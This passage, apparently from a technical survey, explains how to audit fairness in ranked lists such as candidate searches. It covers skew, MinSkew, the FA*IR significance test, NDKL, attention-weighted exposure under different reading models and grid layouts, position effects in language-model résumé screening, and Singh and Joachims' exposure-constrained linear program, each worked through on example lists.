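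Dividing the imaginary person according to the reference shares avoids that problem, but it gives every group missing from the top k the same score, −ln(k + 1), whatever the group's size. On a page of 25, a missing 40% group and a missing 3% group both score −3.26, even though a ranker that orders a large pool at random would leave the 40% group off the page about three times in a million and the 3% group 47% of the time.

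Small groups also can't have their exact share of a short list. A group with a 3% reference share should have 0.75 of a person in the top 25. One person gives it a share of 4% and a skew of +0.29, and nobody gives it a skew of minus infinity, so every page either favours the group or excludes it. Geyik and colleagues also use a rule that each group must have at least its reference share of every prefix, rounded down to a whole number of people. For the 3% group, 0.75 rounds down to zero, so a page with nobody from that group in the top 25 can meet the rule and still have a MinSkew of minus infinity.

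The reference share itself can be zero, which makes the formula divide by zero. Sakai and colleagues note that this happens easily with combined groups, such as men over 90. Raising k or merging small groups makes all these cases rarer, but merging hides differences between the merged groups. When the number of people is very small, the counts are clearer than the logarithm.

### What chance does to the score

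If a ranker orders a large pool at random and 40% of the pool are women, a page of 25 has ten women on average. The number on any one page follows a binomial distribution. Only 16% of pages have exactly ten women, and about 15% have seven or fewer, which is a skew of −0.36 or lower. A skew of −0.36 on a single page is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is biased.

On a large platform, a blind ranker would produce many such pages. He and colleagues tested their monitor on 8,429 job offers. If each offer had a page of 25 candidates and a 40% group, and a blind ranker produced every list, an alarm set at −0.36 would go off for about 1,300 of them. Their industry partners asked for a minimum number of candidates before a metric counts as meaningful, and for an estimate of its reliability. One interval the paper recommends for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 14% to 48%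 for a page with seven women in 25 places. That corresponds to a skew between −1.03 and +0.17, a range that includes parity.

Averaging over many searches reduces the noise in an ordinary score, but it does not bring the blind ranker's average MinSkew to zero. Whenever chance moves a page away from parity, in either direction, one group is below its share and MinSkew is negative. For the blind ranker and the 40% group, the average MinSkew is about −0.19 at k = 25 and −0.09 at k = 100. For a group with a 10% reference share, it is about −0.16 at k = 100. These averages leave out the extremely rare pages with an empty group.

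Before LinkedIn re-ranked its lists, the average MinSkew at 100 was −0.259, further from zero than either of the blind ranker's figures at that depth. Afterwards it was −0.011, closer to zero than blind ranking could get. A ranker can get that close only by controlling the number of people from each group in every list, so an auditor who expects an unbiased ranker to score zero would find fault with one that ignores gender.

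Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between groups. The gap between the best and worst groups and the average distance from the mean both exaggerate the true disparity, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data to get a confidence interval, makes the error worse because the resampling adds noise. In their example with a standard income dataset, the differences between groups looked statistically significant until the researchers corrected for this.

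Their remedy is to subtract the variance that comes from sampling, because the observed variance is on average the true variance plus this sampling variance. An auditor could apply this to one group's share across many searches. If women's reference share is 40% and each search has 25 places, chance alone gives their share of those places a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 / 25 = 0.0096, or a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. If the share varies by about that much from search to search, there is little sign that the site treats some searches differently from others.

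### Testing every prefix

The *FA\*IR* paper builds chance into the definition of fairness. The auditor sets a minimum share p for one protected group and a significance level α, which the paper sets at 0.1. For every prefix of the list, she computes the probability that random draws with success rate p would produce as few protected people as the list has, or fewer. If this probability is α or less at any prefix, the list fails. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, the required numbers are:

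| Length of the prefix | 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 | 9 to 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected people required | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

List A passes. List B fails at the fifth place because it has no women in the first five. List C passes, although women's skew at 5 is −0.69, because a blind ranker would put one woman or none in the first five places 34% of the time. On XING, the search for economists fails at the ninth place because it has only one woman, in first place, among the first nine. The search for copywriters fails at the fifth place because the first woman is seventh.

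Testing many prefixes gives a fair list many chances to fail. Over ten places with p = 0.4, a blind ranker fails about 11% of the time instead of 10%, and the excess grows with the length of the list. Zehlike and colleagues lower the significance level of each test until fair lists fail 10% of the time overall. For p = 0.4, that level is 0.0222 for a list of 100 places and 0.0099 for a list of 1,000. For short lists, there may be no level that gives exactly 10%, because the required number of people at each prefix must be a whole number.

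The correction makes real bias harder to detect. The top 25 needs at least seven women at the uncorrected level of 0.1, but only five at the corrected level of 0.0222, so the list can pass at that prefix even if women have half their reference share. A pass therefore doesn't show that the list is fair, especially when the list is short. A fail is stronger evidence than a pass, although it doesn't explain why women rank low.

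The rule by Geyik and colleagues, which rounds down the required number at each prefix, makes no allowance for chance. If the target is half women and half men, it requires equal numbers of each after every second place. A ranker that ignores gender and draws from an evenly divided pool would meet the rule on one in 32 pages of ten results, and on one in 4,096 pages of 25. The rule is useful as a target for a ranking algorithm, and Geyik and colleagues argue that it is easier to explain than a statistical test. It is too strict for an audit, because most unbiased lists would break it somewhere.

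The test by Zehlike and colleagues handles one protected group and detects only under-representation. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) turns it into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, by averaging the probabilities over all prefixes. List A scores 0.54, list C 0.51 and list B 0.30. A page with the four women in the first four places would score 0.90, so a high score can mean that the protected group has more than its share of the early places.

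### Averaging over many searches

Most audits cover many searches, and averaging skew across them can hide opposite biases. Suppose women are 40% of the matches for both software engineers and receptionists. On a page of 25 results, the site shows five women in the engineer search and 20 in the receptionist search. Women's skew is −0.69 in the first search and +0.69 in the second, so the average is zero even though the site has reproduced a stereotype about who does which job.

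*Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) describes this problem for search results on controversial topics, where an engine can lean towards one view on one topic and the opposite view on another. It proposes also reporting the average of the absolute values. This average, 0.69 in the example, shows the bias but not its direction, so the paper treats the two averages as complementary. *Towards More Accountable Search Engines* reports both and adds the standard deviation across searches. The absolute average has the same fault as the average MinSkew, since a blind ranker doesn't score zero on it.

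Adding up the counts before taking the logarithm gives a different result. The two pages together show 25 women where 20 would match the reference share, so the combined skew is ln 1.25 = +0.22. One advantage of this method is that a blind ranker's expected ratio is exactly 1, whereas the average of its separate skews is slightly below zero, about −0.03 at k = 25 for a 40% group, because the logarithm falls more for a shortfall than it rises for an equal surplus. But adding up the counts also hides the difference between the engineers and the receptionists, so the auditor has to compute a separate result for each occupation to find it.

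Average skew also depends on how employers are weighted. He et al. distinguish a micro-average, which weights each employer by its number of candidates, from a macro-average, which weights all employers equally. Suppose one large employer has 9,000 candidates and a skew of zero, and ten small ones have 100 candidates each and a skew of −0.69. The micro-average is −0.07 and the macro-average is −0.63. He et al. recommend reporting both, since the micro-average describes the experience of a typical candidate and the macro-average that of a typical employer.

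### One number for the whole list: NDKL

Geyik and colleagues propose NDKL to avoid choosing a single k. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. For a prefix of i places, it is the sum over the groups of

share in the prefix × ln(share in the prefix / reference share).

The logarithm in this formula is the group's skew at i. The KL-divergence at a prefix is therefore the average of the groups' skews, weighted by their shares of that prefix. In the example with 20 men in the top 100, it is 0.20 × (−0.69) + 0.80 × 0.29 = 0.09. A group with no members in the prefix has a weight of zero, and its term counts as zero by convention, so its infinite skew doesn't affect the average.

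NDKL computes this number for every prefix and takes a weighted average. The prefix made up of the first i places has weight 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for i = 1, 0.63 for i = 2, 0.5 for i = 3, and 0.29 for i = 10. The next table compares the three lists. Its last row counts the prefixes with too few women to meet the rounding-down rule from the previous sections.

| | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
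| Women's skew at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NDKL | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Prefixes with too few women | 0 | 6 | 4 |

NDKL distinguishes lists that have the same skew at 10 and covers every group at once, but its values are hard to interpret. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) shows that it ranges from zero, when every prefix matches the reference exactly, to the logarithm of one divided by the smallest reference share. For the women and men in the example, the maximum is 0.92. No list with two groups can reach zero, because only one person holds the first place and that person's group makes up 100% of the first prefix. The best possible order of four women and six men scores 0.12. List A's 0.19 is therefore close to the minimum, and the two men in the first two places account for about 95% of it.

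NDKL also doesn't show which group a ranking disadvantages. With an even reference split, a list that favours men gets the same score as its mirror image that favours women. With an uneven split, the scores differ, but for a reason that has little to do with harm. List B, with all the women at the bottom, scores 0.39. A list with the four women at the top scores 0.56, because filling the early places with the smaller group departs further from the reference shares. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag only the list that favours women.

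Advantages and disadvantages at different depths do not cancel each other in NDKL, as Fabris and colleagues note. If a group is over-represented at the top and under-represented lower down, both raise the score. In list C, about 83% of the score of 0.24 comes from the first prefix, where a woman holds the only place, so reading the score as a measure of harm to women would count their best result as harm. An auditor who uses NDKL to find unusual lists therefore still needs skew, or simply the counts, to see what is unusual about them.

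Published formulas for NDKL also differ. Ghosh and colleagues use base-2 logarithms in the divergence, which makes every value 1.44 times as large as with natural logarithms. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* puts the reference shares first in the divergence, so they become the weights. A group with no members in the top places then has a positive weight and an infinite term. Because the first place can hold only one group, this version would be infinite for any list with two or more groups unless the auditor adjusts the zeros.

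Yang and Stoyanovich's three prefix measures differ in how they measure the gap between a prefix and the whole list. One uses the difference in the protected group's share, another uses the difference in the ratio of protected to other people, and the third, which NDKL modifies, uses the KL-divergence. Schumacher, Lutz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* that none of the three shows whether the protected group is over- or under-represented.

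The first cut-off in these measures is the top 10, so on a page of ten only the full page counts, and lists A, B and C all get a perfect score. The ratio version has another flaw. When a prefix contains only members of the protected group, computing the ratio would mean dividing by zero, so Yang and Stoyanovich set it to zero. A prefix made up entirely of women then gets the same value as a prefix with no women.

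They also divide each total by the highest possible value for a list of the same length and group mix, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. Raj and Ekstrand found this maximum difficult to compute when some people's groups are unknown.

Sakai and colleagues prefer the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the actual and reference shares with the midpoint between them. It has a fixed maximum and works even when a reference share is zero. They also point out that both divergences treat groups as unordered categories. In their example, a scholarship list should have 75% of its applicants from the lowest income group and 25% from the second lowest. If one system gives that 25% to the third-lowest group and another gives it to the highest, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for both. For ordered groups such as income or age bands, they recommend measures that account for the distance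 between bands.

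## Weighting positions by attention

Lists A, B and C have the same skew at 10. Their NDKL values differ only because of the prefix weights, which nobody fitted to real readers. Sapiezynski and colleagues start with how a reader divides her attention among the positions in a list.

### From a list to a share of attention

The auditor begins with an alignment vector, which gives the probability that the person in each place belongs to the group. For women in list A it is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. She also needs an attention weight for each place, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose the employer has a 10% chance of stopping after each profile. The employer then sees the first profile for certain, the second 90% of the time, the third 81% of the time, and so on. Dividing each of the ten chances by their sum, 6.51, gives weights that fall from 15.4% for the first place to 5.9% for the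 tenth.

The group's exposure is the product of the two vectors. The auditor multiplies them place by place and adds up the results, so for the women in list A, who hold places 3, 5, 8 and 10, it is

12.44% + 10.07% + 7.34% + 5.95% = 35.8%.

Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 100%. The raw weights of the ten places add up to only 65%, because the rest of the employer's attention goes to later pages. Using the raw weights would understate the women's exposure as 23%.

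To judge from exposure whether a ranking is fair, an auditor needs a population estimate, a distance and a threshold. The population estimate is the reference share, here 40%. Sapiezynski and colleagues use the group's share of the returned list by default. For two groups, they measure distance by dividing the gap between exposure and reference share by a standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the reference share and n is the length of the list. For several groups, they suggest a chi-squared test. List A has a gap of −4.2 percentage points and a standard error of 15.5 points, so its exposure is about 0.3 standard errors below parity. The threshold is the largest distance that still counts as fair, such as one or two standard errors.

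In their comparison of fairness measures, Raj and Ekstrand dropped the threshold and used the distance as a score, which they called attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). If the distance is the plain difference in shares, AWRF is 0.04 for list A, 0.12 for list B and 0.05 for list C. An auditor with many searches can average the scores across them.

A wrong group label at the top of a ranking changes a group's share of attention more than its share of places. Mistaking the man at the top of list A for a woman adds 10 percentage points to the women's share of the ten places, but 15 points to their share of attention. If the employer has a 50% chance of stopping after each profile, the same error adds 50 points to their share of attention.

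### Models of attention

The logarithmic curve gives position i a weight proportional to 1/log₂(i + 1). It comes from nDCG, a standard measure of search quality, and Singh and Joachims use it too. The geometric curve gives position i a weight proportional to (1 − λ)^(i − 1), where λ is the stopping rate, the chance that the reader stops after any given position. In a long list, the reader sees 1/λ results on average, so a rate of 0.1 means ten results and 0.5 means two.

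Published formulas for the logarithmic and geometric curves differ in ways that change results. Raj and Ekstrand list a version of the logarithmic curve that gives the first two places the same weight. They also list two forms of the geometric curve that both use the letter γ, which is a stopping probability in one and a continuation probability in the other. An auditor who enters a continuation probability of 0.9 as a stopping probability gives the first place 90% of the attention.

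In the cascade model, an employer works down the list and is more likely to stop at a candidate who suits her better. Say the chance of stopping is 10% after an ordinary profile and 50% after an outstanding one. If everyone in list C is ordinary, the women's share of attention is 35.3%, the same as with a geometric curve. If the woman in first place is outstanding, their share rises to 42.3%, although no woman gets more attention than before. The employer is now more likely to stop at the first profile, so the men in places 2 to 7 and the three women below them all lose attention. The model also needs an estimate of each candidate's relevance, so any bias in the estimates affects the exposure.

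Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that the logarithmic curve falls too slowly. In a list of 100 results, it gives the last eight together more attention than the first, and in a list of 1,000, it gives the last ten together as much as the first. They also object that the curve has no parameter, so anyone who uses it has to assume that people read results the same way on every service and for every search.

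The estimates for Google quoted earlier, about 30% of clicks for the first result and 90% for the first page, support the first objection. Over 100 results, the logarithmic curve gives the first place about 5% of the attention and the first ten about 22%. The objection is weaker for a single page of ten results, where the logarithmic curve gives the last place 29% of the weight of the first, while a geometric curve with a stopping rate of 0.1 gives it 39%.

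The geometric curve does not fit Google's figures exactly either. A stopping rate of 0.3 gives the first result the right share but gives the first ten results 97% of the attention. A rate of 0.2 gives the first ten 89% but the first result only 20%. Sapiezynski and colleagues acknowledge that one parameter may not be enough, citing findings that the last result on a page gets more clicks than the one before it and that attention drops sharply from one page to the next.

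### Estimating the curve

Fitting the weights to data would settle the choice, but an outside auditor usually can't do that. Besides the differences between sites mentioned earlier, Sapiezynski and colleagues note that companies rarely publish their click data. They add that clicks show only roughly what people looked at, and that recording where people look takes expensive eye-tracking equipment.

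They propose assuming the shape of the curve and estimating only its steepness in a small study. In their example, 16 people look at 27 results on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 21 to 33 results, so the stopping rate lies between 1/33 and 1/21, or 0.030 and 0.048. (The paper prints 0.47 for the upper end, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

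A measured attention curve can also go out of date when the ranking changes. Sapiezynski and colleagues note that some people shifted their attention to lower places in the experiment with reversed Google results mentioned earlier. An operator who re-ranks a list to reach parity under the old curve may therefore not reach it under the new one. The researchers suggest repeating the re-ranking and measuring.

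### The same three lists under different curves

The table gives the women's share of attention on each first page. Their reference share is 40%.

| Attention curve | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to all ten places | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Logarithmic | 32.8% | 27.3% | 41.9% |
| Logarithmic, first two places equal | 32.3% | 24.9% | 37.1% |
| Geometric, stopping rate 0.1 | 35.8% | 28.1% | 35.3% |
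| Geometric, stopping rate 0.5 | 16.1% | 1.5% | 50.7% |

Women in lists A and B get less than 40% of the exposure under every attention curve that falls with rank. The choice of curve changes only the size of the shortfall, which is always larger in list B.

In list C, the direction of the bias depends on the attention curve. The list slightly favours women under the usual logarithmic curve but disfavours them under the version that weights the first two positions equally. Under the geometric curve, women get less than 40% of the attention at stopping rates up to about 0.36 and more at higher rates. They therefore get more than their share only if the employer reads fewer than about three profiles on average.

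An operator who knows the attention curve can also use it to build a list that meets the target, but the result can look strange. In an example by Sapiezynski and colleagues, the smaller group makes up a third of the list and the curve is steep. The fairest order by this measure puts one member of the smaller group first, followed by a block from the larger group, because first place alone gives the smaller group its share of attention. Someone who reads further down than the model assumes would see a very uneven list.

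### Searching for a curve that makes the list fair

Because the true curve is usually unknown, Sapiezynski and colleagues use what they call the Viable-Λ test. The auditor tries every stopping rate in a range and records those that bring the group's exposure within the threshold. The list is unfair if no rate meets the threshold, or if people could not plausibly browse the service at any of the recorded rates.

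On a page of ten places with a 40% reference share, exposures from 24.5% to 55.5% are within one standard error of parity. List A passes at stopping rates up to about 0.34, list C up to about 0.55, and list B only up to about 0.13. List B therefore passes only if employers on this site would read about eight or more profiles on average in a long list. A recruiter who needs a shortlist might well read that many, and list B would then count as fair even though all four women are in the last four places.

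The test is lenient by design, because its null hypothesis is that the list is fair and a single plausible curve is enough to keep that hypothesis. With the default reference, any list passes if the curve is flat enough, just as a short list passes under equal attention. An auditor who doesn't limit the range of plausible curves therefore learns very little from a pass. Narrowing the range makes the test stricter, which is why Sapiezynski and colleagues recommend a small study of how many results people view.

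### How much evidence a list contains

The standard error in the test has a different problem. It depends on the length of the list, as if every place counted equally, but under a steep curve a few places decide the result. If chance alone fills each place, with probability p of a woman, the variance of the women's exposure is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights. An equally weighted list has the same variance when its length is 1 divided by that sum. For a geometric curve on a long list, this effective length is

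(2 − λ)/λ.

At a stopping rate of 0.5, it is 3. The next table applies this to a list of 100 places and a group with a 40% reference share.

| Stopping rate | Effective number of places | Correct standard error | Standard error from list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 28 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.1 | 19 | 11 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.02 | 76 | 5.6 points | 4.9 points |

The binomial test therefore overstates the evidence, and the error grows as the curve gets steeper. If the pool is evenly divided and the stopping rate is 0.5, a ranker that orders people at random produces exposures spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 places, the one-standard-error range is 45% to 55%, so only one random list in ten would pass. At two standard errors, two in ten would.

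The search over curves lets biased lists pass, while the narrow error bars make unbiased lists fail when the auditor tests any single steep curve. An auditor with a good estimate of the curve can avoid both faults by computing AWRF with that curve and taking the standard error from the weights. She can also shuffle the list many times and count how often a random order gives a gap as large as the real one.

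### Three case studies

Sapiezynski and colleagues tried the test on three services to demonstrate it, not to accuse any of them of bias. For the résumé site, they used Le Chen and colleagues' searches for 35 job titles in 20 American cities. Of the 692 lists with any results, 412 had at least 100 candidates. For about 92% of these, at least one attention curve brought the exposure of women and men within one standard error of their shares of the list. Around 6% looked biased against women whatever the curve, and 3% against men (the figures are rounded). With a tolerance of two standard errors, every list passed.

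The 8% failure rate is weak evidence of bias. If the search for a curve went no flatter than a stopping rate of 0.02 on a list of 100, which corresponds to viewing 50 results on average in a long list, a ranker that ignored gender would fail at one standard error about 8% of the time under that curve alone. The difference between women and men is stronger evidence, because chance should produce failures equally often in both directions. The researchers also tried nine curves, for readers who view between 10% and 50% of the results on average, and women were under-represented more often than men under all nine. The 412 lists come from a few job titles repeated across cities, so they are not 412 independent tests.

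On the dating service, which group seemed to lose out depended on how steep the attention curve was. White profiles ranked first in 54% of the 672 lists, although they made up 48% of the profiles in an average list. Black profiles appeared in the other high positions more often than their reference share. Under the steepest curves, more lists were therefore unfair to Black users than to others. For readers who see 30% to 45% of the results, more lists gave Black users extra attention. Under the flattest curves, the two kinds of list were about equally common.

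Combining several lists from this service made a pass more likely, because the service reshuffled its results between visits and a group that did badly in one list often did better in the next. With steeper attention curves, it took more lists to make the combined result fair, as expected when each list has only a few effective places.

The third test measured political leaning, so each result had a score instead of a group. The score ran from −1 for websites that only Democratic voters share to +1 for those that only Republican voters share, and the attention-weighted average showed which way a page leaned. The researchers picked three of 1,443 queries to illustrate the effect of the curve. The results for "financial regulation" were neutral under any curve. Nearly all the results for "medicare reform" came from liberal-leaning sites, but the first came from a strongly conservative one,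 so the page leaned conservative under a steep curve. The results for "obamacare continue" leaned conservative under a flat curve and liberal under a steep one. The last two pages are similar to list C, where a single result at the top offsets many below it.

### Grids

Many services arrange results in a grid, where an item's place in the list no longer corresponds to its distance down the page. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2023) reviews eye-tracking studies of such pages. Some found that people look along an F-shaped path starting at the top left, and others found that people look most at the middle of the screen. Attention also fell more slowly than in a single column, and people often skipped whole rows.

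They adapted the geometric and cascade curves to two of these habits. In the row-skipping version, the reader either looks through a row or skips it with a fixed probability, so her attention to a result in the fourth row doesn't depend on her patience with the first three. In the slower-decay version, each new row multiplies the weights by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which partly offsets the earlier decline. They computed AWRF and a merit-based measure on grids of different sizes and concluded that fairness measurement needs an attention model designed for the layout.

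The slower-decay formula shows how much the layout can matter. The table gives the women's share of attention for the same ten people in the same order, using the paper's default values of a 50% chance of continuing and a factor of 1.9.

| Layout | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 16.1% | 1.5% | 50.7% |
| Five columns | 16.1% | 2.7% | 50.0% |
| Two columns | 28.0% | 8.5% | 40.5% |

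List C gives women well over 40% of the attention on a wide screen and is almost exactly at parity on a narrow one. The layout alone causes this difference, so an auditor who tests only a site's desktop version may reach a conclusion that is wrong for people on phones.

It also matters how a site handles results that no longer fit in a row. Some sites move them to the next row, and others cut off the right-hand side of the list. If a site shows list A in two rows of five and then cuts each row to two columns, the four people still visible are all men, even though list A spreads women most evenly through its ten places.

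### How recruiters read a list

No one has published a curve of how recruiters divide their attention, but some evidence suggests its rough shape. Some screeners at the company that Alvarez and colleagues studied read the whole pool, so equal weights are a reasonable first model for them.

A screener who stops once she has found enough qualified people produces an attention curve unlike any in the table of three lists. If she wants four people and half of all candidates meet the requirements, she always reads the first four profiles, reaches the seventh 66% of the time and reaches the tenth 25% of the time. Women then get 35.8% of the attention in list A, 23.6% in list B and 28.1% in list C. The figure for list C is lower than under any curve in the earlier table, because first place no longer gets more attention than the next three.

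The order of profiles can also affect how a reader judges each one after opening it. Alvarez and colleagues cite a study of college admissions officers in which the same applicant did better after weaker applicants than after stronger ones. Attention weights leave out such effects because the weights depend only on position and, in the cascade model, on whether the reader has already stopped.

*Making Talk Cheap (2025)* estimates how many applications employers considered on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term jobs and many applications are never read. Based on clicks, rankings and arrival times, the average was about 12 per job. It rose to about 17 after language models that can write applications became available, but the share of applications that employers considered fell by about 14 percentage points because many more arrived. In a geometric curve, averages of 12 and 17 results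 correspond to stopping rates of about 0.08 and 0.06, close to the 0.1 in the earlier table. Because the paper assumes that employers are more likely to consider early and highly ranked applications, it provides evidence about how many they read but not about how steeply attention falls.

Auditors of recruiting sites who lack an attention curve often count how many members of each group appear in the top results instead. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, sent identical queries to LinkedIn's recruiter search on five consecutive days. Their two "exposure disparity" metrics, deviation from group proportions and MinSkew, don't use attention weights. They found gender gaps in the first 100 places, which fill four pages.

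The repeated searches showed that some groups' positions changed more from day to day than others', which affects exposure but can't be seen in a single list. A candidate who ranks fifth on one day and drops off the list for the next four can be seen only by recruiters who searched that day, while one who stays in tenth place can be seen all week. To measure this, an auditor would have to add up the position weights over days.

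### When a language model reads the list

Some employers now give a language model a batch of résumés and ask it to choose. The model processes the whole batch, so it has no stopping rate, but the order of the résumés can still affect the choice. The natural equivalent of an attention weight is the probability that the model selects the candidate in a given position when all candidates are equally good.

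*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models by having them choose between two matched CVs for jobs in 70 professions. Over about 30,700 choices, the models picked the first CV 63.5% of the time. All but one favoured the first CV by a statistically significant margin, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second. The CVs were synthetic and similar in quality, so the models had little other reason to prefer one.

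A later experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They made some résumés stronger or weaker by adding or removing qualifications, and showed each pair in both orders. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. Two of the models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. When the models saw four résumés in all 24 possible orders, they were most likely to pick the strongest when it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

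The quality of the candidates may explain part of the difference. *Fragile Preferences (2025)* found that models tend to favour the first of two candidates when both are strong, and that this effect changes with quality. Models can also overlook the middle of longer inputs. Du and Liu (2026) address this problem for batches of résumés in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*. They separate the effect of position from a preference for certain labels, such as "A" over "B". An auditor who changes the order of the candidates but keeps each label in the same position would confuse the two effects.

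These results contradict the assumption, shared by every curve in this section, that higher places get more attention. Reversing the geometric curve with a stopping rate of 0.1, so that tenth place gets the most weight, changes the women's share to 44.2% in list A, 52.8% in list B and 47.6% in list C. List B, which is the worst for women when a human reads the list, becomes the best. The reversed curve is only an illustration, because the experiments by Roy and colleagues used at most four résumés.

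Layout affects the choices of AI shopping agents too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three agents choose among eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and varied prices, ratings and labels at random, in 500 arrangements for each of eight product categories. All three agents favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If all eight products were identical, the estimates imply that the top-left one would get 37% of GPT-4.1's purchases, 11% of Claude's and 13% of Gemini's, compared with 12.5% if position had no effect.

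The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a page, and telling them to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effects. Newer models have since replaced these agents, so which columns they favored matters less than how quickly such preferences change. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

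An auditor can measure a model's attention curve far more easily than a recruiter's, because it doesn't require click logs or eye-tracking. She gives the model the same candidates many times in random order and counts how often it picks the candidate in each position. The result holds only for that model version, number of candidates and prompt wording, so she has to repeat the measurement whenever any of them changes.

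## Exposure in proportion to merit

Sapiezynski and colleagues compare a group's share of attention with a fixed reference share, whereas Singh and Joachims compare the group's attention with its relevance. Singh and Joachims also give a method for finding the ranking most useful to the searcher among those that meet a fairness condition.

### Exposure as an average over many rankings

Singh and Joachims describe a probabilistic ranking with a table P, with a row for each candidate and a column for each place. The entry P_ij is the probability that candidate i appears in place j. Each row adds up to 1 because each candidate appears in exactly one place, and each column adds up to 1 because each place holds exactly one candidate. Such a table is called a doubly stochastic matrix.

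A candidate's exposure is the average attention weight of the places she gets:

exposure of i = P_i1 v_1 + P_i2 v_2 + … + P_iN v_N,

where v_j is the attention weight of place j and N is the number of candidates. Any attention curve fits the formula. With the logarithmic one, someone who comes first in half of the lists and sixth in the other half has an exposure of (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.68.

The site measures a ranking's usefulness to the searcher by multiplying each candidate's exposure by her relevance and adding up the products. In matrix notation this is uᵀPv, where u lists the relevance scores. With logarithmic weights, it is the expected discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the quantity that is normalized to give nDCG.

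Usefulness and exposure both depend only on P, which keeps the problem small. For 25 candidates, P has 625 entries, whereas a probability for every possible order would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ numbers.

### The linear program

The site now looks for the P that makes uᵀPv as large as possible, subject to these conditions:

- every row and every column of P adds up to 1;
- every entry lies between 0 and 1;
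- fᵀPg = h.

The last condition expresses fairness. The vector g has one number for each place, usually the attention weight, so Pg lists the candidates' exposures. The vector f has one number for each candidate, which encodes her group and, in some versions, her relevance. The target h is zero in all the paper's examples. Since the objective and the conditions are linear in the entries of P, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. A site with more than two groups can add one fairness condition for each pair.

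Singh and Joachims work out three versions of the fairness condition. Demographic parity requires the two groups to have equal average exposure. With three men and three women, f is 1/3 for each man and −1/3 for each woman.

The disparate treatment constraint requires average exposure to be proportional to average relevance, so each entry of f is also divided by the relevance of the group. The disparate treatment ratio (DTR) measures how far a ranking is from meeting it:

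DTR = (men's average exposure / men's average relevance) / (women's average exposure / women's average relevance).

A DTR of 1 is parity, and a value above 1 means that the women are at a disadvantage.

The disparate impact constraint requires each group's average click rate to be proportional to its average relevance. The paper assumes that users click on a candidate if they see the candidate and find them relevant, so a candidate's expected click rate is their exposure times their relevance. The disparate impact ratio (DIR) is the DTR formula with average click rates in place of average exposures.

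### What the names do not mean

The names come from law, but the ratios do not measure the legal concepts. In American employment law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as sex or race. A site that sorts everyone by relevance and never uses gender can have a DTR far from 1 without treating anyone differently because of gender. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI résumé screeners, explains that the plaintiff first shows a disparity in outcomes, and the employer may then justify it by job-related criteria consistent with business necessity. DIR includes relevance in its formula from the start, and nobody has to show that the relevance score reflects what the job requires.

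Singh and Joachims took the word "treatment" from research that regards a recommendation as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the resulting click as its effect. Raj and Ekstrand object that the exposure a system gives people is an impact, so they rename DTR the exposed utility ratio (EUR) and DIR the realized utility ratio (RUR). The survey *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) also uses these names. Raj and Ekstrand report the logarithm of each ratio, so 0 means parity in their results.

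### The six job applicants

In the worked version of the job example, the three men have relevance 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and the three women 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Sorting by relevance produces the 45% gap in exposure described earlier and a DTR of about 1.75. The table compares the sorted list with the most useful ranking under two of the constraints.

| Ranking | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | DTR | DIR | Loss of DCG |
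|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | 1.75 | 1.82 | none |
| Equal exposure | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43% |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.39% |

Fairness costs the employer very little here. The paper reports that equal exposure lowers DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031. (The printed figures match relevance scores 0.01 higher than the stated ones, but the drop is the same with either set.)

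The table also shows that DIR is 1 when exposure is equal, not when it is proportional to relevance. Expected clicks include relevance as a factor, so dividing them by relevance cancels it and leaves roughly exposure alone. If everyone within each group is equally relevant, the disparate impact constraint is identical to demographic parity.

How much demographic parity lowers DCG depends on the relevance scores. Suppose the men's scores were 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the women's 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Demographic parity doesn't depend on relevance, so it would produce the same ranking as before, with a nearly irrelevant person in about every other position. DCG would fall by about 21%.

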